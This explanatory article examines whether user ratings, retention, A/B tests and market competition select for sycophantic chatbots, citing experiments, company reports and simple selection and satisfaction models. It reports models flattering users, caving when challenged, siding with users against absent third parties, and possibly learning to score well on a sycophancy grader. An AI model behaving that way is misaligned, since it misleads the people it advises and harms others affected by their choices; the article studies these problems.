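# User demand as a selection force favouring sycophantic and engaging AI models

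## How users' reactions decide which models spread

A chatbot is a computer program that answers people in ordinary language. It runs on a large language model, a system that has learned from a vast body of text to predict how a passage continues. A company then trains the model further to hold a conversation. The most widely used chatbot, ChatGPT, is made by the American company OpenAI. In December 2026 it had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, and more than 100 million people paid for it on consumer and business plans, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026).

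Companies that sell chatbots track which answers users rate well, whether users come back and whether they subscribe. The companies then train models for the traits that users reward, release the versions that have those traits and keep them running, and drop the others. Critics fear that this process, called market selection, favours models that flatter and works against decisions companies make for safety.

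Flattery probably matters most when people ask about their own lives, which is a small part of what they ask. The leading uses of ChatGPT are practical guidance, writing and information-seeking, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). The most recent count of personal advice is in *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), by Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. Anthropic sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and found that in roughly 6% of them, users asked what they themselves should do. OpenAI's researchers, using data up to mid-2025, classed 1.9% of ChatGPT conversations as advice on relationships and feelings or personal reflection, as The Nightly's *ChatGPT’s most searched* reported. Much of the difference is probably because Anthropic also counted health, careers and money. Relationships made up 12% of its guidance conversations, or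 about 0.7% of the whole sample. Even so, if one ChatGPT user in a hundred asks for such advice in a given week, that is 12 million people.

### Sycophancy, warmth and engagement

Sycophancy means agreeing with, praising or validating a user beyond what the facts or the user's interests warrant. Warmth is a friendly, caring tone, with or without sycophancy. Suppose someone writes: "I'm quitting my job next month to write a novel. I have four months' savings. My sister calls it reckless, but she's never believed in me. It's a good plan, isn't it?" A chatbot could answer in any of four ways.

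| | Cold | Warm |
|---|---|---|
| **Candid** | "No. Four months is too short to finish a novel and find new work. Save more or cut your hours first." | "I can hear how much this book matters to you. Four months worries me, though, because you could run out of money halfway through. Could you try shorter hours first? Your sister may be anxious about the money rather than doubting you." |
| **Sycophantic** | "Yes. Four months is sufficient. Your sister's objection has no merit." | "I'm so proud of you! Four months is plenty for someone with your drive. Your sister just can't see what you see." |

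Both answers in the bottom row make the doubtful factual claim that four months is enough. They also take the user's side against the sister without her account. This is social sycophancy, which means affirming the user's actions, outlook or self-image without justification, as distinct from agreeing with a factual claim. It is harder to catch because no reference work shows whether the sister is right. Anthropic found this pattern in real conversations, where Claude sometimes agreed outright that the other party was in the wrong based only on the user's account.

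*Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) separates informational, cognitive and affective sycophancy, according to whether the chatbot goes along with a user's factual claims, judgements or feelings. Drawing on the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of "face", the self-image a person presents to others, it describes sycophantic answers as protecting the user's face too much, either by endorsing misguided choices or by withholding a needed correction. It attributes this behaviour to the chatbot's training data and the goals its developers set, so calling a model sycophantic does not imply the kind of motive a human flatterer usually has.

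Researchers do not agree on how to measure sycophancy. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, found five main methods in the literature. In one, researchers ask the model "Are you sure?" and count how often it abandons a correct answer. In another, they give the model an invented user profile and check whether its answers shift to suit that user. None of the studies reviewed measured whether people perceived the answers as sycophantic. Anthropic's automatic grader used different criteria, including whether Claude pushed back, held its position under challenge and praised ideas in proportion to their merit. It found sycophancy in 9% of guidance conversations and 25% of those about relationships. These rates are useful for comparing Claude's sycophancy across topics, but they can't be compared directly with another laboratory's figures.

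Engagement is how often and how long people use a product, and retention is the share of users still using it after a given time. Both measure users' behaviour rather than the qualities of a model's answers. A blunt chatbot that is good at tax questions may have excellent retention, and a gushing one may bore people within a week.

### From a raw model to a chatbot

Developers begin with a model that has only learned to continue text, then train it further in a stage called post-training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) outlines this stage. Developers first train the model to produce answers similar to a broad set of good ones written by people or existing models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, a reward signal scores each answer, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less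 likely.

People cannot score millions of answers by hand, so developers usually train a second model, the reward model, to predict human judgements. Paid annotators see two answers to one prompt and pick the better. A standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turns those picks into scores. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, then

P(annotator prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

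Equal scores mean a 50% chance that the annotator prefers A, and a one-point lead for A means about 73%. Training adjusts the scores until they fit the recorded picks as well as possible. The formula doesn't account for why an annotator picked an answer, so a pick made because the answer is correct raises its score in the same way as one made because it is flattering.

OpenAI combines several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them. The company decides how much weight each signal gets, and these weights shape the finished model.

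### Five channels

Users' reactions affect training most directly through the buttons beside an answer. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments at Meta, whose chatbot lets people attach a heart to a reply. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to estimate the chance that a reply would earn a heart. They then trained versions of a chatbot on three combined rewards, weighting helpfulness at 0.7, safety at 0.3, and hearts at 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Only about one message in a thousand received a heart, so a small, self-selected group of users does the choosing, and engineers decide how much that choice counts. A heart records a reaction to one reply, usually straight after reading it, so it doesn't show whether the advice worked out. It also leaves out the opinions of everyone who pressed nothing. Hearts are concentrated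 in conversations involving companionship, recommendations, personal writing and goodbyes, and tastes from those conversations may carry over into answers about other things.

Before a release, companies run A/B tests, in which randomly chosen users get a new version and analysts compare their behaviour with everyone else's. OpenAI looks at thumbs ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. Managers then decide what to do with the data. The results are averages and cover only the trial period. In Meta's trial, which had at least a million prompts for each version, a version lightly trained to earn heart reactions raised the rate of hearts from 0.1% to about 0.11%, a difference that only just cleared the usual threshold for statistical significance. A harm that occurred in one prompt in 100,000 would appear about ten times in a group that size, and the reaction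 buttons would not record it.

A reward model that predicts users' reactions well can partly replace live tests. Han and colleagues compared their reward model's average score for each of ten earlier model versions with the change in hearts in live tests, and found a correlation of 0.95. They propose using the score to block releases that users would like less, alongside separate checks on helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety. Past users' reactions would then help decide which models are released.

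Retention works over days to months. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure at OpenAI by April 2025. A memo to staff that October set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of December. OpenAI's spokesperson told the reporters that returning users show the product is useful enough to come back to. That is surely true of many users, but people also return out of habit or loneliness. An earlier study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that the people with the worst mental and social outcomes were, on average, those who used ChatGPT the most. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people already in difficulty may have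 used it more. A count of daily users would look equally good in either case.

Approval and retention are loosely connected. Among new users of Meta's chatbot, a rise of ten percentage points in the share of hearts on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of still being active in days 8 to 14. For a user who would otherwise have a 50% chance of staying, that means a chance of about 52%. This is a correlation, and people who like a chatbot on the first day might have stayed whatever its tone. The versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions and tended to bring conversations to a close, so a model that people like more may give them less to respond to.

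Payment is a slower and less precise signal. Subscribers decide month by month whether to renew, and a user who pays nothing can switch to a rival at any time. Roughly one ChatGPT user in twelve pays, according to the December figures. The $20-a-month plan also includes agents that watch a user's email and calendar, so a cancellation is very weak evidence of whether the chatbot flattered too much or too little. Growth figures don't isolate the effect of the model's manner either. OpenAI missed its goal of a billion users by early 2026 as competition slowed its growth, according to US media reports relayed by The Express Tribune's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). In November the head of its consumer product told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, in *OpenAI*, that ChatGPT had gained 200 million weekly users in 60 days.

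Who pays for a model also matters, since having more users evidently doesn't always bring in more revenue. According to Mediasat, Anthropic has about 40 million customers and took in $17 billion in its latest quarter, while OpenAI, which has far more users, takes in $10 billion a quarter. When an employer buys the subscription, the buyer is often not the person the chatbot might flatter.

The remaining channel is public rankings by user vote. On sites such as LMArena, visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer, and the site ranks models by the results. The voters are volunteers who judge a short exchange within minutes, so their votes don't show what happens when someone follows the advice or how a model behaves with a person who has talked to it for months.

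### Selection among answers, versions and products

These channels act at three levels, at very different speeds. The first is training, which selects among answers. In Meta's experiments, the model wrote four answers to each prompt, the training procedure kept the one with the highest score, and the next update pushed the model towards it. Around 10,000 such steps took one or two days. Users influence this level only through a reward model built on past reactions.

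Before release, users' reactions help decide which candidate version of a model ships. For an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, which OpenAI withdrew within days, engineers made many versions, kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety, and gave those to some users. Staff still made the final decision. OpenAI shipped five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. Selection among products in the market is slower still and gives the company the least control, because customers can go elsewhere.

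Pressure from user demand can be strong at one level and weak at another. A company might train a model on users' heart reactions and then refuse to release it. Or it might train and release a candid model and lose customers to a rival whose model flatters them.

User demand selects for flattery, in more than a loose sense, only if three conditions hold. Models must differ in how much they flatter, because otherwise users' choices cannot change how much flattery there is. These differences must affect which models survive or get copied, and they won't if users choose by price or coding skill and ignore tone. And the tendency to flatter must pass from one generation of models to the next.

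Inheritance is the least obvious of these, since a new model does not descend from an old one as an animal does from its parents. One link is training data. OpenAI fine-tunes partly on answers from existing models, so a new model can pick up an older one's habits, and a reward model trained on last year's heart reactions passes on the preferences users had then. Companies can also adopt each other's methods. Han and colleagues published their recipe, including the weights, and any company with enough users could try it. Staff bring methods with them too, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe OpenAI hiring thousands of people, many from technology giants whose products aim to hold attention. Rivals can also imitate a popular model's manner by studying its answers, without access to the model itself.

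Flattery can also persist without any user choosing it, when it comes with other traits that the developer wants to keep. After withdrawing the April update, OpenAI went back to its March version because it did not want to lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. Altman, the company's chief executive, had counted the March version among the "too sycophant-y" ones as well.

The comparison with natural selection breaks down at one important point. Developers can see what is happening and step in.

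### Choices made for safety

A safety-motivated choice is a developer's decision to change, limit or withdraw a model to prevent harm, even if users like it as it is. Anthropic's work on relationship advice is an example. Users pushed back against Claude in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% elsewhere, and sycophancy was twice as common in guidance conversations where users pushed back. To protect users' long-term wellbeing, the company wrote artificial scenarios based on the ways people push back and trained its next models on them. In tests that made the models continue real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as its predecessor on relationship questions. Anthropic cautions that it cannot attribute the improvement to the new training data alone. It did not report whether users liked the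 new answers less, so the effect on user demand is unclear.

Companies may withdraw a model for reasons unrelated to safety, such as its running costs or because users find it irritating. Real decisions combine several motives. OpenAI's reversal in April 2025 followed loud complaints from users, but the company also cited risks to mental health. In February 2026, OpenAI retired GPT-4o against the wishes of devoted users, who had saved the model once before, as Fortune (2026) reported.

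Pressure from user satisfaction may oppose safer choices systematically or only sometimes. If it does so systematically, the safer version should lose on most topics and through most channels, and lose by more as a company gives users' reactions more weight. If it does so only sometimes, the result should depend on the subject, the user and how long the company waits before measuring. Meta's experiments give some support to both views. Heart reactions generally rose with helpfulness but moved in the opposite direction from safety, partly because people seldom reward a refusal even when it is right. At OpenAI, users' complaints helped get the April update withdrawn, but six months later the head of ChatGPT, who had overseen that update, warned staff that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users.

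## The view that the market rewards flattery and works against safety

On this view, companies will go on selling flattering chatbots even when they know that the flattery does harm. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to mitigate the harm, and they call for regulation. The argument has four premises:

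1. People rate validating answers higher than candid ones and are more willing to return to the chatbot that gave them.
2. Companies train and select models for ratings and return visits.
3. The harm comes later or falls on other people, so ratings and return visits miss it.
4. A company that gives up flattery loses users to a rival that keeps it.

If all four hold, flattery persists unless something outside the market stops it. Cheng and colleagues suggest that regulators could require companies to test models for sycophancy before release.

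Experiments or company records can test the premises about users, companies and harm. The premise about rivals concerns the structure of the market: how easily users switch, what else affects their choice, and whether anyone can make a company pay for the harm it causes. It could be false even if the other three are true. For example, a company without serious rivals could make its chatbot more candid and keep most of its users.

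### The evidence behind the premises

Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues rated sycophantic answers higher and said they were more likely to return. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot about a personal situation. Asked which they wanted to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. They mostly said it understood them best, and they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. The 45% who did not choose it are still a large group of potential customers for a rival.

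OpenAI has come close to conceding the premise about companies. After withdrawing its April 2025 update, it said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*. In October, the head of ChatGPT warned that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, declared a "Code Orange" and wrote that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen", according to New York Times reporting quoted in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. The Decoder attributes the pressure to a valuation of about $500 billion, which OpenAI could justify only with extraordinary revenue growth. The warning gives some support to the premise about rivals too, though it shows only what managers feared. It doesn't establish that the new model's safety put people off, because that model differed from the old one in many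 ways.

Ibrahim and colleagues have the most direct evidence that ratings miss the harm. They assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot or to none, and those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it 12 times over three weeks. The sycophantic group consistently felt more understood and found the conversations more helpful than the neutral group did, but they reported less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). A company that looked only at session ratings would have shipped the sycophantic version. The effect is small and comes from an exploratory measure. The two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people and did not differ in emotional well-being.

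Some of the harm falls on people other than the user. Cheng and colleagues found that people who had discussed a conflict with a sycophantic chatbot were less willing to apologise or make repairs. The friend who doesn't get the apology can't rate the chatbot's response. Economists call harm to someone outside a transaction an externality, and markets are generally bad at correcting externalities because neither buyer nor seller bears the harm.

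Users can also miss harm to themselves. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices worked on problem-solving tasks with a highly sycophantic chatbot and a less sycophantic one. Most could not tell the two apart, and they rated both equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable. But they reported more engagement in the task and more improvement with the less sycophantic chatbot. These results support the premise about ratings but weaken the premise about preferences, because a company gains nothing from flattery that users don't enjoy more.

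### The comparison with social media

Several people who hold this view cite social media as a precedent. Social networks show people the posts most likely to keep them scrolling and make money by showing them advertisements while they scroll. Cheng and colleagues conclude from this precedent that developers must look beyond users' immediate satisfaction to protect their long-term well-being.

Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI for two years, resigned in February 2026 over the introduction of advertisements in ChatGPT. She called her New York Times essay "OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit", according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026). She worries about what a company does to its product once it depends on attention, though she does not object to advertising itself. *OpenAI researcher quits over ChatGPT ads, warns of "Facebook"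 path* quotes a passage in which she says OpenAI already optimises for daily users, "likely by encouraging the model to be more flattering and sycophantic". She cited press reports for this and did not claim to have seen it herself.

Her timing reflects a difference in how the two businesses make money. A social network earns more the longer people scroll. A ChatGPT subscriber on the $20 plan pays the same for ten messages as for a thousand, and every answer costs the company money to produce, so heavy use by subscribers is profitable only if it stops them from cancelling. Advertising brings the chatbot business closer to Facebook's, because each conversation is another chance to show an advertisement. OpenAI says it does not optimise for activity solely to generate advertising revenue.

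The comparison with social networks is weaker on harm than on incentives. *How chatbots could spark the next big mental health crisis*, a column in the technology newsletter Platformer, notes that researchers agree on little about how social networks affect well-being. The size of the harm that chatbots are predicted to repeat is therefore still in dispute.

Another Platformer column offers a subtler version of the view. It grants that OpenAI may well reduce self-harm and delusions among its users, but says the company will also be working to make people depend on its products for work, entertainment and much else. If that is right, a fall in the worst cases would not refute the view, because companies have good commercial reasons to prevent scandals. A better test would be whether companies also reduce mild flattery that users like and that causes no scandal.

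### Hendrycks's selection argument

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) presents the argument in its most general form. Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: variation, inheritance and unequal success. None of these requires genes, and Hendrycks argues that AI systems meet all three, so competition between companies and between armies will spread the traits that help a system get adopted, including traits nobody would choose. He calls such traits selfish, meaning that they spread the system at other people's expense, with or without intent.

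Sycophancy is one of Hendrycks's examples. People who train a model reward it for saying what they believe is true. When they are wrong, they reward the model that repeats their mistake, and the result is a "yes man". He expects imitation to spread successful traits further, as when TikTok's competitors copied its addictive short clips. He also thinks careful developers cannot solve the problem alone, because less careful ones will outcompete them. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) argues that amoral competition can select for traits that people consider immoral.

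Sycophancy takes up only a few sentences of Hendrycks's paper, which is mainly about future AI agents that act on their own and gain power. In another of his examples, web browsers, heavy competition improved the product because users could see that Internet Explorer was slow and kept breaking pages, and they abandoned it. Mathematical models of competition also give mixed results. In *A Market for Accuracy* (2025), users choose whichever firm makes accurate predictions for them, and competition leaves them better off. *Market Games for Generative Models* (2026) has an example in which adding a third model to a market lowers users' welfare from 0.85 to 0.84, because both platforms switch to the same strong model and minority tastes go unserved. Competition therefore leads to Hendrycks's conclusion only if users also reward the harmful trait or fail to notice it. Flattery is a good candidate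 for such a trait because it feels like good service.

### How a small advantage adds up

Hendrycks bases his argument on the Price equation, a general formula for how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next. A simpler relative, the replicator equation, is sufficient for two versions of a chatbot. Counted month by month, it is

x′ = x · r_A / r̄, where r̄ = x · r_A + (1 − x) · r_B

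Here x is version A's share of all users this month and x′ is its share next month. Versions A and B keep fractions r_A and r_B of their users from one month to the next, and r̄ is the average fraction kept across both versions. A's share grows whenever r_A is larger than r_B. Each month the ratio of A's users to B's is multiplied by r_A / r_B.

In an invented example, version A flatters and keeps 92% of its users each month, while version B is candid and keeps 90%. Each starts with a million users. After 12 months the ratio of A's users to B's is (0.92 / 0.90)¹² ≈ 1.30, so A has about 57% of the remaining users. After 24 months the ratio is about 1.69 and A has 63%. Both versions have shrunk by then, A to about 135,000 users and B to about 80,000, because the example leaves out new users.

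This is slow, but a preference too weak to change the market quickly can still determine which version a company ships. If A and B were two candidates in one company's A/B test, with a million users each, the company wouldn't wait two years, because a two-point gap after one month would be far too large to be chance. If managers decided on retention alone, they would give A to everybody, and its share would jump from 50% to 100%.

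The example assumes that the gap stays the same, that price and quality don't change, and that no regulator or developer steps in. The result depends heavily on these assumptions:

| What happens | A's share after 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| All assumptions hold | 57% | 63% |
| Users tire of flattery, and after three months the two retention rates swap | 47% | 40% |
| B improves at coding or cuts its price and keeps two points more | 50% | 50% |
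| 100,000 new users join each version every month | 54% | 55% |
| A regulator or the developer withdraws A after six months | 0% | 0% |

If new users are split equally, A's share never rises above 56%. To take over the market, A must also attract more new users, for instance through recommendations from its existing ones.

Nobody has published the figure that matters most, which is how much flattery alone changes retention over a year. There are reasons to expect the gap to close and reasons to expect it to last. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes users who noticed the flattery, felt manipulated and from then on used the chatbot only for practical tasks. Many of them thought companies had made it flattering on purpose to keep people engaged. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) models the opposite case, in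 which flattery stops users from noticing that the AI no longer fits them. The probability that someone uses the AI is

P = exp(−γ · (1 − s) · d²)

where d is the distance between the user's values and the AI's picture of them, γ is how sharply people cut back when they perceive a mismatch, and s, between 0 and 1, is how far sycophancy hides it. If γ · d² equals 1, a user whom the AI doesn't flatter uses it with probability 37%. At s = 0.8 the probability is 82%, although the AI fits the user no better. The formula assumes that sycophancy hides the mismatch, so it shows what would follow from such concealment and is no evidence that it occurs.

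### Some validation or ever more

People may like some validation without wanting ever more of it. This is probably the most serious objection to the logic of the view, because it can grant that people prefer a flattering chatbot to a neutral one and still deny that the pressure keeps rising. Suppose retention depends on the amount of agreement a as

r(a) = r_max − k · (a − a*)²

where a* is the preferred level of agreement, r_max is retention at that level, and k is how fast retention falls on either side of it. Below a*, companies gain users by adding validation. Above it, they gain users by removing some. Selection then brings models to a* and holds them there.

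Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found signs that chatbots are already near that point. They had 1,500 people make economic and social decisions, some after talking to an ordinary chatbot and some after talking to one instructed to be more sycophantic. People rated the more sycophantic version slightly lower, by 0.07 points for usefulness and 0.03 for enjoyment on five-point scales. The researchers also tested 54 other models from eight companies and found no significant rise in sycophancy since 2024, though every model gave more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. These findings are consistent with Ibrahim and colleagues' study, in which a majority favoured the sycophantic chatbot over neutral or challenging ones. People may well want more validation than a neutral chatbot gives, but no more than current products give. Conlon and Schwardmann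 caution that the results may differ for matters closer to a person's identity or ego, where flattery worries critics most.

The objection defeats the prediction that flattery will increase endlessly, but the four premises imply only that it will persist. If a* lies above the level that is good for people, a company that moves towards the safer level still loses users every month. A stable level of flattery may also do harm. In the live conversations that Cheng and colleagues studied, the sycophantic model endorsed users' actions about as often as leading products do, and it still left people about 10% less willing to repair a conflict than a model that disapproved of what they had done. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulates users who update their beliefs exactly as probability theory prescribes. Those who suspected sycophancy spiralled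 into false beliefs much less often than naive users, but some still did. They soon detected an extremely sycophantic chatbot, so a moderate, steady level could be harder to guard against.

Whether today's level of sycophancy does net harm depends partly on what people would do without the chatbot. Cheng and colleagues compared a sycophantic model with a disapproving one but didn't include a group that received no advice. Conlon and Schwardmann included such a group. In their tasks, the ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, but it still made people's answers more accurate where a correct answer existed, and on average it moved their choices away from their initial leanings.

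## The view that the market limits flattery

A chatbot that flatters too much can lose customers. Compliments get in the way of most everyday tasks, and praise carries no information if the chatbot praises everything. Users who notice this can complain, change the settings or try a rival, often for free. This gives the company a commercial reason to cut back on flattery, whether or not it cares about safety, and gives its rivals a reason to advertise that their models flatter less.

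People who take this view predict that competition will bring models to the level of agreement users prefer and will hurt a company whose models agree more than that. OpenAI's withdrawal of its April 2025 update to GPT-4o is an example.

### A simple model

Let v be the amount of validation in a chatbot's answers, and suppose that a user's satisfaction is

S = u + a·v − b·v²

Here u is how useful the answers are, a is how much the user enjoys the first bit of validation, and b is how quickly more of it starts to grate. (In the retention formula above, a meant the amount of agreement.) A little more validation changes satisfaction by a − 2b·v per unit. That is positive when v is small and negative when v is large, so satisfaction peaks where it equals zero:

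v = a / (2b)

With a = 4 and b = 1, the best level of validation is v = 2. At v = 4, the user is no better off than with no validation, and a company at that level would gain by flattering less.

Validation may also make the answers less useful, for instance when the chatbot leaves out an objection the user needed to hear. If each unit of validation lowers usefulness by c, the best level of validation falls to (a − c) / (2b). Once c is as large as a, the best level is zero.

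Users can only react to a loss they notice, however. If they notice a fraction p of it, competition brings companies to (a − p·c) / (2b), which is higher than the level that is best for users. With a = 4, b = 1 and c = 2, the results are:

| Share of the lost usefulness that users notice | Level of validation companies settle on | Users' true gain compared with no validation |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | 1 |
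| Half | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| None | 2 | 0 |

In the bottom row, competition gives users exactly the level of validation they prefer, but they gain nothing because the help they lose cancels out the pleasure. If c were above 2, they would be worse off than with a chatbot that never validated them.

The view therefore depends heavily on how much users notice. A programmer finds out quickly that bad code doesn't run, but someone who asks whether they were right to fall out with their sister may never find out that the answer was bad. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, sycophantic answers left people more convinced that they were right, which suggests that p is low for questions like these. The model also leaves out harm to anyone other than the user.

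### How users detect flattery and respond

Some users notice sycophancy and test for it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* draws on 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025, found by searching Reddit's ChatGPT forum for 73 words related to sycophancy. The easiest sign to spot was stock praise at the start of an answer. One user, who relied on ChatGPT for a startup, deliberately gave it weak business ideas and found that it backed them all. Users also put the same question to other chatbots, or reworded it with a different slant to see whether the answer changed to match.

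Their responses varied. About 8% of the discussions concerned custom instructions to make ChatGPT more critical. Some users learned to skip the compliments. Some switched to a rival chatbot, including the startup founder, who praised Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, for calling an offensive joke rude. Others limited their use of chatbots to practical tasks.

Only users who leave send the company a clear signal. Someone who stops asking ChatGPT for personal advice but still uses it for spreadsheets avoids most of the harm, yet still counts as a returning user. So does someone who stops the flattery with custom instructions. Retention could therefore stay high while many users distrust the product's advice.

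Users of the forum were also divided over flattery. The researchers estimated that 9.5% of the discussions expressed negative feelings about sycophancy or related behaviour and 10% expressed positive ones. These estimates are rough because they come from counting emotional words. Many of those who valued validation were isolated or dealing with trauma, and some said it had helped them recognise abuse. In the model, these users have a high a, and c may be negative for some of them because encouragement makes the help more useful. If a company sells one AI model to everybody, its best level of flattery is an average that may suit neither group.

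The study can't show how often users notice flattery. Its search terms picked out people who were already discussing the subject, and users who never notice flattery have no reason to complain. Users who stopped using ChatGPT may also have left the forum.

### Candour as a selling point

Companies have begun to advertise that their models flatter less, as the view predicts. When Google launched Gemini 3 in November 2025, *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* promised a model "trading cliché and flattery for genuine insight". Fortune's (2025) report on the launch described generic flattery as a much-disliked feature of chatbots.

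OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the technical report that accompanied the model's release that August, describes two tests of sycophancy. On a fixed set of messages resembling real traffic, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model and 0.040 for its slower reasoning model. In early A/B tests with real users, whose results OpenAI called preliminary, the main model gave sycophantic answers 69% less often to free users and 75% less often to paying users. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal in training. If a similar grader produced the test results, part of the improvement could come from the model learning to score well with that grader.

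Measured sycophancy depends heavily on the choice of test, as Anthropic's figures show. In its automated audit, one Claude model plays a user over dozens of exchanges and another model grades the answers. Anthropic reported that its three Claude 4.5 models scored 70–85% lower for sycophancy than Claude Opus 4.1, which it had already considered very good on this measure. It then had the new models continue older conversations in which earlier versions of Claude might have been sycophantic. Opus 4.5 changed course appropriately in 10% of them, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 in 37%. These rates look worse than they are, because Anthropic had not selected conversations that had gone wrong, so some may have needed no correction.

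Anthropic explained the gap between Haiku and Opus by saying that it had trained Haiku to push back, found that this could feel excessive to users, and reduced the tendency in Opus 4.5. This is close to the model of the preferred level, except that the company moved towards more agreement. Users' tastes can evidently push a company in either direction, depending on where it starts.

Anthropic measured an improvement in Claude Opus 4.7's relationship advice, but in the general audit the model's score was very similar to those of earlier models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026), a blog post about the company's technical report. Anthropic's expert testers also saw the model give in when users pushed back. A company could quote the relationship test to get a good headline or the audit to be cautious.

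Companies sometimes claim that a model flatters less without publishing a comparison. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, to give shorter answers with less flattering language. The announcement included no comparative results on flattery, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026). OpenAI reported that the new version made more factual errors than the previous one on all six of its measures, and that its score on a set of health questions fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100. In the model above, reducing validation makes answers more useful or leaves them unchanged. In practice, an update changes many things at once, and users may get a chatbot that is both less flattering and less reliable.

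### Independent measurements

Researchers outside the companies disagree about whether models are becoming less sycophantic. The best evidence for improvement comes from *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (Parikh, 2026), which tested models from many companies on the same scripted conversations. In one, a user insists that 5 × 9 = 54 and becomes contemptuous. In another, the user wants praise for quitting their job to become a day trader. Among 38 models, the oldest third gave in 43% of the time, compared with 23% for those released since mid-2025.

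Parikh also asked 45 models to choose between two reasonable options, such as naming a cat Luna or Willow. He put each question neutrally and then in a form that invited agreement: "Luna is the better choice, right?" Early GPT models agreed 4 percentage points more often when the user added "right?", while the newest agreed 28 points less often. Claude models went from 7 points more to 32 points less. But when he replaced "right?" with "maybe?", all 45 models agreed more often than with the neutral question, by 19.6 points on average. Part of that rise may be legitimate, since "maybe" weakens the claim.

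Google's models have a less steady record. *The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) scored 8,830 answers from eight versions of Gemini to prompts designed to provoke sycophancy, on a scale from 1 to 5 (most sycophantic). Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 1.43, Gemini 2.5 Pro 1.94 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview 1.42. These scores support Google's claim for Gemini 3 when it is compared with the previous generation, but the best Gemini 3 model scored about the same as Gemini 2.0 Flash. Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, which got the best score, was also the main judge. DeepSeek V3 checked a sample, and its scores mostly agreed.

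Keough also found that a short instruction to put truth ahead of agreement cut the average sycophancy score across all the models from 2.21 to 1.16. If a few sentences can reduce sycophancy that much, companies largely choose how much of it remains in their products.

Other results are mixed or point the other way. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) found that GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o in the ordinary chat window, though still substantially so. When the researchers tested one model twice through OpenAI's API, two months apart, its behaviour completely reversed, so a single test can quickly go out of date. Owen Queen and a colleague at Stanford University repeated the original tests for 50 well-known quirks of language models on 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. Nearly half the quirks had practically disappeared, but three had grown stronger, including the tendency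 to agree with the user (Губайловский, *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, a Russian news report).

Some of this disagreement probably arises because the tests measure different things. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) notes that two established tests rank the same models in opposite orders. Gemini was the most sycophantic on a test of agreement with factual claims and the least sycophantic on a test of social sycophancy.

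Companies may have reduced the sycophancy that users easily notice, such as caving in to a bully, and done less about subtler kinds, which would explain several of the results. Conlon and Schwardmann, who found no significant trend since 2024, compared the arguments a model gave for and against the user's leaning, a comparison few users would make. The model above would predict this pattern, since companies gain little by removing flattery that users don't notice. Keough's results fit less well, because the Gemini models were most sycophantic when users openly demanded praise for their intelligence.

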